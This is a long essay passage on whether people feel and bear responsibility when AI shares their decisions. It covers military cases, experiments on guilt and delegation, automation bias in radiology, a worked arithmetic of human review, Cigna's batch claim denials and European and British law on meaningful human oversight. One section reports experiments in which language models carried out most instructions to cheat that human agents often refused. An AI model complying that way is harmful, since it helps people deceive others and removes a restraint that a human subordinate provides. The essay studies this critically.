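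Another Ranger officer has described the feeling that Scharre fears losing. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recounts a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours in, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in on his platoon, and his snipers and machine gunners reported movement. He authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost his eyesight. Ramos remembers his stomach dropping and immediately telling his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own. He thinks that AI might have prevented the mistake by comparing the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, but he still opposes letting a machine decide whom to kill.

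Ramos's sense of responsibility didn't prevent the mistake, but it made him admit it at once, and armies depend on such admissions to learn from their errors.

### Regret without fault

Bernard Williams explained in "Moral Luck" (1976) why such a feeling can be fitting even when nobody has done wrong. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Everyone who saw the accident regrets it, but the driver also feels what Williams called agent-regret, because he is the one who hit the child. His friends will rightly tell him that he isn't to blame, but Williams noticed that people would have doubts about a driver who accepted this consolation too easily.

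The driver may owe no damages, isn't culpable, and can fully explain what happened. He may still want to do something for the family, and a cheque from his insurer won't satisfy that wish. Agent-regret doesn't require him to believe that he did wrong, so he need not be confusing what he caused with what he did wrong. He only has to believe that he killed a child, which is true, and he could hardly understand that and remain calm.

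Deliberate killing in war is different because the soldier intends it. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* draws on Michael Walzer's view that leaders may have to use violence to prevent a greater evil but are still responsible for the "moral remainder", which is what weighs on them after a justified decision to do harm.

Suppose the lorry in Bernard Williams's example drives itself, with a supervisor in the cab. The supervisor can say that he was only watching, and the engineer who trained the software was not there. Agent-regret is about what a person has done, and both can truthfully say that they did rather little. A child could then die without anyone feeling the agent-regret that Williams's driver felt, even if a court orders someone to pay damages.

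### Restraint or injury

Some people think it would be a serious loss if people stopped feeling responsible, because that feeling restrains their decisions. Someone who expects to feel guilty afterwards has a reason to check the target again. Filler warns that drugs and implants meant to eliminate soldiers' guilt, hesitation or remorse may also eliminate "the moral friction that prevents atrocity". He makes a related point about software, which can let commanders experience violence as "technically authorized rather than personally owned". According to the Australian Army Research Centre, pessimistic military ethicists fear that AI will undermine the average soldier's self-restraint, while optimists expect it to reduce civilian casualties.

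The opposing view is that feeling responsible harms people without improving what they do. Moral injury is lasting psychological harm from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's moral beliefs. Freethink reports that supporters of autonomous weapons hope to spare soldiers this harm, much as Danaher hopes to spare doctors the distress of tragic choices. Ramos's case partly supports this view. He plainly cared about what he was doing, but he had false information, and caring more wouldn't have corrected it.

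Both views can be true, because the fear of regret comes before the decision and the injury comes after it. But an army that removed all the distress would probably also lose the restraint that comes from fearing regret, because a soldier who knows he will feel nothing has no regret to fear.

Machines don't always make people feel less responsible, however. According to Filler, long hours of high-definition surveillance often expose drone operators to the consequences of a strike and to moral injury, although critics have often worried that distance would detach operators from the people they kill. What people see may therefore matter more than how far away they are. An insurance doctor who sees only a discharge date on a form may feel much less responsible than a drone operator, even though he is nearer to his patients than she is to her targets.

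Some experimental evidence suggests that feeling responsible makes people repair the harm they do. *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* describes a study in which players' errors caused a partner pain, and participants could choose to bear part of it. They took on more pain when only they had made an error than when both players had. The study involved no machines, but the result suggests that sharing a mistake weakens the urge to make up for it.

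### Cheating with a dial

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people behave worse when a machine acts for them. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned the total they reported, in cents. In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

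| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported each roll themselves | About 95% |
| They told the machine exactly what to report for each number | About 75% |
| They chose one of three sets of examples to train the machine | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, those in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same. The pattern also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers people reported instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest.

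Someone who turns the dial towards profit never has to tell the machine to lie. Köbis and colleagues think this reduces the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen, as dishonest. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Zoe Rahwan compares cheating through a machine to sending a drone into a shop to fetch an item instead of shoplifting in person. An insurance executive who sets a target for shorter hospital stays similarly never has to write that a particular woman must go home on day 17.

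This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't show that people felt less responsible, only that they cheated more. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about their moral emotions but found no clear interpretation of the answers.

The vagueness of the instructions may also matter more than whether they go to a machine or a person. A manager can give a human employee a vague instruction too, such as to maximise profit, and ask no further questions. When Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, they found no evidence that participants requested more cheating from machines than from humans. In another experiment, participants earned money and owed a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. The difference was small, with participants intending machines to declare 83% of their income and human agents 85%.

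The agents differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 95% of them in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. These were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the figures may not apply to current ones. But they suggest that replacing a human subordinate, who might refuse, with a machine can remove a restraint even if the person in charge feels as responsible as before.

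### Sharing the decision

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, asked people directly how responsible they felt. The participants, 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, played drone operators. In each trial, they read about the enemies, allies, civilians and infrastructure near a target and decided whether to attack. Sometimes an AI system gave a recommendation before they decided. They had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide. After seeing the result, they rated their responsibility for the decision from −100 ("not at all responsible") to 100 ("fully responsible").

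The average rating was 75 without AI and 69 with it. It was also slightly lower when participants had 4 seconds rather than 15, especially in the trials that posed a moral dilemma. These differences were statistically significant but small. The six-point drop with AI is 3% of the scale, and participants who had help from AI still felt largely responsible.

Salatino and colleagues reported that AI had no effect on how often participants attacked. The rate depended on the scenario, at 96% of trials where an attack was clearly justified, 60% of dilemmas and 2% of trials where it was clearly wrong. The study had no human adviser for comparison, so advice from a fellow officer might have lowered the ratings just as much.

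*Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) compared choices about money made alone, with another person, and with a computer, in an experiment with 399 people in Jena, Germany. Someone deciding alone could take €12 and leave another person €2, or give each of them €10. In a second group, two people decided, and the selfish division took effect only if both chose it. In a third group, a computer replaced one of the two. Participants knew that it chose each option as often as a person in an earlier session had.

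People who shared a decision with another person felt 14 points less responsible for the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people who decided alone. People who shared it with a computer didn't feel significantly more or less responsible than those who shared it with a person. The reduction therefore seems to come from sharing the decision, whether with a person or a computer.

Guilt didn't differ significantly between the groups. Selfish choices were somewhat more common when people shared the decision, but not significantly so. Each group had only about 60 people making active choices, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. An earlier study that Kirchkamp and Strobel cite found a large effect, with 26% choosing selfishly when deciding alone and 65% when two people decided together.

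The lower ratings in Jena may have been accurate, because neither decider could impose the selfish division alone and so each had less control over the outcome. That explanation does not apply to the Belgian cadets, because the AI only advised them and the decision remained entirely theirs. Their six-point drop is smaller but more troubling for anyone who relies on a human in the loop to take full responsibility.

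Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, varied how much each participant's choices contributed to the training data of an algorithm that then made moral choices. When each person had less influence, more of their decisions were selfish. People who label data alongside thousands of others may reason the same way. But the experiment changed participants' actual influence, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of feeling responsible.

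### Measuring the feeling indirectly

People asked to rate how responsible they feel may give the answer they think is expected, particularly officers, who know what they are supposed to say. Some psychologists therefore measure the sense of agency, the feeling of causing something through one's own action. They ask people to estimate the time between an action and its effect, because people tend to judge the interval as shorter when they feel they caused the effect.

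PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* describes a game in which participants had to stop a growing shape before it turned red and cost them points. They played either alone or with a virtual partner called Bobby, who would step in if the shape grew dangerously large. Participants playing with Bobby were in a similar position to a safety driver whose car will probably brake by itself, though the driver faces more serious consequences.

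Soldiers may have a weaker sense of agency even when no machine is involved. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* compared junior cadets with civilians. The civilians' estimates indicated less agency when they followed orders than when they chose freely, while the cadets' estimates indicated little agency in either case.

It is also unclear whether commanders feel they have caused what their subordinates do. *Only giving orders?* sets out a pessimistic hypothesis that nobody in a chain of command feels responsible, because the commander didn't carry out the act and the subordinate didn't choose it. An earlier experiment discussed in the paper found no sign, on the time measure, that leaders or followers felt agency over the final outcome. Scharre's worry that machines will remove the feeling of responsibility assumes that people had it before, which may often be untrue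 in large organisations.

People can have a weak sense of agency, the feeling that an act is their own, while behaving well. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, officer cadets who disobeyed orders had a lower sense of agency than civilians who disobeyed, even when the cadets did so for good ends.

### Whom observers blame

How responsible a person feels and how much other people blame them can change in opposite directions. A machine's involvement might make an operator feel less responsible but lead other people to give them more of the blame.

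In a 2020 study, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to judge hypothetical crashes in which a human and an automated system shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more. When both had, participants blamed the human more than the machine. This fits Elish's account of the moral crumple zone, although the participants were judging short descriptions rather than real crashes with months of news coverage.

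Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* reports on a study led by the philosopher Louis Longin in Munich, in which participants held AI driving assistants partly responsible even though they regarded them as tools. They assigned no responsibility to a similar instrument that didn't use AI.

People who hand over a decision completely may be treated more leniently than people who supervise. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), participants could delegate a task that affected someone else's pay, and the people affected then evaluated them. Participants received less blame for a bad outcome when a machine caused it than when they caused it themselves, and delegating did not reduce their credit for a good one. If this holds outside the laboratory, a manager who hands a task to a machine gets more protection from blame than the operator who watches it. An organisation would then have a reason both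 to automate its decisions and to keep an operator.

Newer work looks at teams of people and AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) opens with a bank whose lending team pairs an AI model with an employee and has been systematically rejecting qualified applicants. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham point out that most earlier research examined either a single agent or a human supervising a machine, so little is known about how people divide blame when a human and a machine both act independently. This gap matters because AI agents increasingly work this way.

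### From feeling less to deciding worse

None of these experiments has shown that feeling less responsible makes people decide worse. The Belgian and Jena studies found a change in feeling without a clear change in behaviour, while Köbis and colleagues found a change in behaviour without a clear change in feeling.

*Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt* asked 128 adults to imagine a restaurant bill with an error in their favour. They were less willing to report the error if an AI system had made it than if a waitress had, and lower guilt statistically accounted for the difference. But the AI system was on the other side of the transaction and didn't share their decision. Participants may also have felt less guilty because no waitress would get into trouble, and they only reported what they would do in an imagined situation.

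In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants divided money between themselves and another person, and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave away less, and people who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it. Because participants chose whether to involve the AI, some may have already planned to be selfish and used it as an excuse. Yet prosocial participants were more likely than selfish ones to involve it, perhaps because they would feel guiltier about keeping more money. Conscientious employees may therefore be especially keen to share decisions with an AI.

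All these experiments have low stakes. A participant in the die-roll task could earn at most 60 cents, and the Belgian drone operators carried out only simulated attacks. Köbis and colleagues note that behaviour in die-roll tasks predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices, so their results are probably relevant to everyday dishonesty. Nobody has similar evidence that behaviour in a simulated attack predicts behaviour in a real one. Random assignment can show that a machine causes a change in the laboratory, but the size of the change may be very different when lives are at risk. Higher stakes could make people feel fully responsible whatever the machine recommends, or make them more eager for an excuse. A rating given seconds after a decision also can't measure the kind of regret that Ramos was still writing about seventeen years later.

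A better study would follow professionals through decisions that matter. For example, researchers could randomly assign hospital doctors to three groups and have them review discharge dates for several months. One group would decide alone, one would receive a colleague's recommendation, and one would receive the same recommendation from an AI system. This would separate the effect of the machine from the effect of sharing the decision. The researchers would plant errors in some files and catch them before they affected a patient. Experts who didn't know which group each doctor was in would assess the other decisions.

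Comparing feelings with decisions still wouldn't prove that one causes the other, so the researchers would also have to change the feeling while keeping the information the same. Half the doctors in each group could sign a letter telling the patient, "I made this decision", while the others sent an unsigned notice. The 2026 review *From testbeds to high-stakes work* supports varying this feeling, because it finds that the effects of AI autonomy depend partly on whether people can still feel legitimate ownership of the work. The study would also need to measure the doctors' distress months later.

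Armies could run a similar study in exercises. In *Robots in the moral loop*, 62 cadets worked for three months with either a human or a robot adviser that gave the same practical support. A larger version could test whether participants who felt more responsible noticed more of the civilians near a target. If they did, the result would support Scharre's view that unease about killing protects people. If they felt worse but noticed no more civilians, the case for sparing them that feeling would be much stronger, though Williams would still think something was wrong with someone who killed and felt nothing.

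## Whether a human reviewer can change the outcome

A reviewer who feels fully responsible for a decision can still make it worse. She will correct some of the machine's mistakes, but she will also sometimes overrule it when it was right. She reduces the number of errors only if she does the first more often than the second.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose that an AI system is wrong in a share *e* of its cases and that a reviewer looks at all of them. She corrects a share *c* of the errors and wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct outputs. The error rate after her review is:

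e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

This is lower than *e* only if:

e × c > (1 − e) × f

For example, an insurer's tool recommends ending cover for 10,000 patients and is wrong in 500 cases (5%). The reviewer corrects 40% of these errors, which leaves 300, but she also wrongly overturns 3% of the 9,500 correct recommendations, which adds 285. Her review therefore raises the number of wrong decisions from 500 to 585, and the error rate from 5% to 5.85%.

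Rearranging the condition gives c/f > (1 − e)/e. This means *c* must be more than 19 times *f* if the tool is wrong 5% of the time, and more than 99 times *f* if it is wrong 1% of the time. The table gives the results for the same reviewer working with better and worse tools.

| Tool's error rate | c must exceed f by a factor of | Error rate after review (c = 40%, f = 3%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 14.4% |
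| 10% | 9 | 8.7% |
| 5% | 19 | 5.85% |
| 1% | 99 | 3.57% |

This reviewer reduces errors only if the tool is wrong more than about 7% of the time. If the tool were wrong 1% of the time, even a reviewer who caught every error would add more errors than she removed if she overturned more than about 1% of the correct outputs. Review therefore becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone as systems improve, even if reviewers don't get worse.

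Put more simply, if each case has only two possible answers, review reduces errors when more than half of the reviewer's overrides are right. In the example, she overrode the tool 485 times and was right 200 times.

The sum counts all errors equally, which is often wrong. Each of her 200 corrections kept a patient in care who needed it, while each of her 285 mistakes cost the insurer some days of nursing it didn't owe. Anyone who thinks wrongly ending care is at least one and a half times as bad as wrongly extending it should want her to stay.

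It also covers only the correction of errors, one of the nine roles Crootof and colleagues listed. A reviewer who gives the patient honest reasons, or who is willing to show mercy, may be worth having even if she adds a few mistakes. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight to protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy. In hiring, the company that built a system and the employer that uses it may interpret fairness differently, so there may be no agreed "true" outcome to count errors against. However, an organisation that presents its reviewers as a check on the machine's mistakes can't use this as an excuse for never counting them.

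### Automation bias in radiology

The main threat to *c* is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Researchers have measured it most carefully in radiology, where they can show doctors a wrong suggestion when they already know the right answer.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that appeared to be from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

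The very experienced radiologists corrected about 46% of the errors and departed from about 18% of the correct suggestions, so by the formula they would have improved on the AI only if it was wrong more than roughly 28% of the time. For the inexperienced group, the threshold is about 50%. The calculation is harsh, because radiologists often disagree about the exact grade and some of those departures may have been reasonable. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how doctors respond to what they think is a new product rather than to a tool they use every day.

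People may defer without realising it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes another mammography study, in which the share of cancers found by a typical reader fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave the all-clear. Eye-tracking showed that readers had looked at these cancers less often and for less time. A reader who has barely looked at a tumour isn't in a position to overrule the AI about it, even if her contract gives her the final decision.

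A reviewer can also reach the right judgment and still not act on it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists received wrong estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where trainees had categorized the image correctly, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI.

Doctors don't always defer to machines. Many breast-screening programmes have two people read each scan, and *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examines what happens when AI replaces the first reader. When the first reading was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the correct decision were about twice as high if that reading came from AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with AI, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more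 false alarms at the setting the researchers had chosen.

### Overruling the machine in the wrong places

An experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, casts doubt on the idea that reviewers should counter automation bias by overriding the machine more often. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination in hiring and lending.

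The researchers first had 528 members of the public do sums against the clock and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They used the results to train two kinds of AI to predict who would do well. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and mildly favoured Germans over Italians. The "fair" kind ignored both. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between two applicants 12 times, with advice from the generic AI, advice from the fair AI, or no advice. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

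The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, which discriminated, although Gaudeul and colleagues had warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Without advice, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI, and Italians also fared worse with the generic AI. The professionals' own prejudices affected their choices just as much with AI as without it.

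However, they often overrode the AI. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, reports that they picked the applicant the AI rated higher only about 55% of the time, even when its ratings of the two were quite different. Choosing at random would have given 50%. The paper attributes this to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software, and notes that most participants would have earned more by always following the advice. A high override rate is poor evidence of human control, since participants often overrode the AI to suit their own preferences rather than to correct its errors, and its bias still affected the overall result.

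The experiment also illustrates that a count of errors leaves out discrimination. The generic AI was about 92% accurate and the fair one about 85%, so a reviewer who made the generic AI's decisions less discriminatory might also have made them less accurate.

Real recruiters can read a whole application and meet the candidate, but these participants saw only six characteristics in a table, so they had little chance of knowing anything the AI didn't. In later interviews with 13 of them, participants said they needed clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, which is a problem if the company benefits from the bias.

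### Do people improve on the machine?

Researchers often measure whether AI makes people more accurate without measuring whether those people improve on the AI's own accuracy. For example, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that people reading X-rays became 13.4 percentage points more accurate when the AI's feedback was right and 4.8 points less accurate when it was wrong. The readers therefore gain accuracy overall if the AI is usually right, but a hospital can't tell from these figures whether they would do better than the AI working alone.

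Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) made both comparisons in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, using 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as the insurer's doctor does.

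The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI at the task, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI alone. In one set of experiments, the AI was 73% accurate at detecting fake hotel reviews and people were 55% accurate. When people reviewed the AI's answers, accuracy fell from the AI's 73% to 69%. At identifying birds, the AI was also 73% accurate, but people were 81% accurate, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

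If that is right, better AI makes the problem worse, because people will be the weaker partner at more and more tasks. Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, though, so the same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the numbers. By October 2026 they had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Newer models had not changed this pattern.

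That average may not apply to any particular hospital or office. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, and individual results varied enormously. The researchers checked their agents' work on 30 papers at each stage. The comparison is also demanding, because an organisation has to choose between a person and a machine before it knows which will do better.

Some recent studies have found that people can improve on an AI's performance. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5% of questions correctly alone, and people working with the AI model GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o by itself. They improved even on questions that GPT-4o couldn't solve alone. The paper attributes the gains to people's skill at drawing useful answers out of the model, checking them for errors, and relying on them to the right degree. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and current models are far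 stronger, so people may now add less. An insurance doctor who receives only a discharge date and a space for his signature also can't use this skill.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a different arrangement, in which nobody reviews anyone else's diagnosis. Researchers pooled more than 40,000 diagnoses that medical professionals and AI models had made of about 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than professionals alone or AI alone because people and machines tended to make different mistakes. The professionals reached their diagnoses without seeing the AI's answers, so automation bias couldn't make their errors more like the AI's. A hospital could copy this by asking the doctor for a discharge date before showing her the tool's, although it would lose some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

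### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer may also become less useful over time, because people stay good at a task by doing it. A doctor who relies on AI for most of her cases gets less practice at finding problems herself.

The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked back at examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths. According to HMP Global Learning Network, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The Hospitalist reports that all the doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that the researchers had expected such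 experienced doctors to be less affected.

Scientific American reports that the study compared the three months before the change with the three months after it. That is very little time for doctors to lose a skill they have practised thousands of times. They may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off, which would be easier to reverse. The study also didn't assign doctors or patients at random. Once a centre has AI, the patients it examines without it may differ from those it examined before. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex, but they could not adjust for every difference.

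One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre noted that AI still finds more cancers overall, and asked whether a loss of human skill therefore matters. It may not matter to a patient examined with AI, but it does matter to the argument that a human reviewer makes AI safe, because that argument relies on the doctor noticing what the machine has missed. An organisation that measured its reviewers' performance only in the first month could be relying on an outdated value of *c*. But the colonoscopy study tested doctors working without AI, so their ability to check its output may not have fallen by the same amount.

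### Three hundred thousand signatures

Reviewers in the experiments looked at each case, but doctors at the American insurer Cigna rejected claims without opening the patients' files, according to an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Cigna's system, PxDx, compared each test or procedure with a list of the diagnoses for which the company would pay, and marked any mismatch for denial. A doctor then signed the denials in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said that 50 took only 10 seconds.

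Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Ten minutes per claim would have taken 50,000 hours. At 1.2 seconds, a reviewer corrects almost no errors and introduces almost none, so *c* and *f* are both close to zero and review leaves the error rate almost unchanged. The doctors' signatures could satisfy a rule that a doctor must decide, even though their reviews could hardly have changed any outcome.

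One of those claims was for a $350 blood test that confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency. Cigna called the test medically unnecessary, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer reversed the denial seven months after the test. Van Terheyden is a doctor and knew how to persist, but Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal.

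Cigna called ProPublica's reporting biased and incomplete. It said that it created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, that the reviews took place after treatment and so denied nobody care, and that it was incorrect to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. PxDx is a simple matching system rather than modern AI, and Cigna (2025) denies in its answer to a class action that PxDx is an "algorithm", but the relationship between the software and the person who signs is the same however the software is classified.

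At the end of March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of that suit proceed. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty survived, given that Cigna itself requires a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. The judge dismissed the claims that Cigna had improperly denied benefits but let the plaintiffs amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). The parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that in August 2026 they were still questioning witnesses and had not yet argued whether the case could proceed as a class action.

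Debby Day, a doctor who worked for Cigna for nearly 15 years, opened the files she reviewed and found many errors. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that she caught wrong names, wrong body parts and wrong diseases in cases that nurses had prepared. In one case, a newborn needed an epilepsy evaluation, but the nurse had listed the mother as the patient. Day's correction prevented an almost certain denial. She says her bosses told her to work faster and warned that she might lose her job. The errors she found came from people, but a reviewer needs just as much time to find errors made by software.

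### What override rates reveal

Public agencies seldom publish how long staff spend on each case, but there are some figures on how often staff depart from the software. From 2014, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the research group AlgorithmWatch reported in 2019 that they did so in fewer than one case in 100, partly because they lacked time and feared their supervisors. In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to assess whether prisoners are likely to reoffend. The newspaper *La Vanguardia* found in 2021 that staff disagreed with it 3.2% of the time.

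These override rates limit how many errors reviewers can have corrected. If the Polish system was wrong about 10% of people, clerks who changed fewer than 1% of its results corrected less than a tenth of its errors, even if every change was right. But a 1% override rate would be about right for a system that was wrong 1% of the time. To tell a good tool from a passive reviewer, we need to know how often the tool is wrong as well as how often it is overridden.

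In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect, and a tool gives them a risk score for each report. For a time, a software fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs and display wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with the correct ones in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). The screeners had changed their decisions in response to the tool, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

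A later study of the same tool, by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022), found that screeners also reduced a racial disparity. If the scores alone had determined which reports were investigated, the difference between investigation rates for Black and white children would have been 20%. The screeners' decisions reduced it to 9%. That is a benefit if the disparity was unjust, but investigation rates can't show which children were in danger.

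The Allegheny screeners succeeded where the recruiters in the European experiment failed, most likely because they had information the tool lacked. The tool calculated its scores from administrative records, while the screeners knew what the caller had said and so had a reason to doubt a score that didn't fit the caller's account. The recruiters saw only what the AI had already used, so when they disagreed with it they had little to rely on except their preferences.

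### When review helps

Review is most likely to reduce errors when the reviewer has relevant information that the machine lacks, has time to use it, and can disagree without being punished. It also helps if she is good at the task and forms her own view before seeing the machine's output. None of the experiments tested all these conditions together, and the evidence for some of them is thin. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their comparisons between types of task and ways of working don't establish causes.

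Which cases she reviews also matters. Suppose the insurer's tool can flag 1,000 of its 10,000 recommendations as doubtful, and 300 of those are wrong. The reviewer from the earlier example now reads only the flagged ones. She corrects 120 errors and adds 21, so total errors fall from 500 to 401, whereas reading every file increased them. However, she will miss the 200 errors in the unflagged recommendations, and those may be the strangest ones. The scheme also fails if the tool can't identify its doubtful recommendations.

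Hardly anybody knows *e*, *c* and *f* for a system in real use. The public figures are mostly override rates and review times. To estimate *e*, *c* and *f*, independent experts would have to recheck a random sample of the decisions that reviewers upheld and of those they overturned, without knowing which were which. The samples must be large when the system makes few errors. If 1% of the upheld decisions are wrong, rechecking 1,000 of them will turn up about ten errors, too few to compare one group of reviewers with another. Researchers would also have to repeat the rechecks over several years to learn whether reviewers lose their skills.

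In some fields, rechecking a decision can't show whether it was wrong. A prisoner who stays in prison because of a high risk score has no chance to show that he would have obeyed the law, so the mistakes that keep people locked up are harder to find than the mistakes that let them out. Insurance denials should be easier to check, because an independent doctor can reread the file, as one did for van Terheyden. But ProPublica's records show only how many claims Cigna's doctors denied and how quickly. If 5% of patients appeal, nobody rechecks the other 95% of cases, and without them we can't know how many of the denials were wrong.

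## Rules and designs that give a reviewer real control

A law that requires only a doctor's signature can't stop a doctor from signing 50 denials in 10 seconds. Lawmakers and judges in the European Union, Britain and California have therefore begun to look at what the person who signs actually does.

### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation might try to avoid it by adding a person at the end of the process. The Court of Justice of the European Union made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its clients made the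 decisions.

The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. If only the lender made a decision, as SCHUFA claimed, the woman could not have got an explanation from anyone, because the lender didn't have the information the agency held.

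Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless a contract makes it necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The prohibition applies even if nobody complains. If the scoring is based on a contract or consent, the person can also give her side, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells predicted discharge dates to European insurers. If the insurers' doctors nearly always followed the dates, the company would arguably be making the decisions. The court didn't say how often a prediction must be followed for this to apply, and agreement rates alone couldn't settle it. A better test would be to show doctors the same files with different predicted dates and see whether their decisions change with the date, which would mean the tool is determining the outcome.

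### Britain's five criteria

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

The statute leaves "meaningful" to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. In draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), it lists five things that the person should do or have:

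- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

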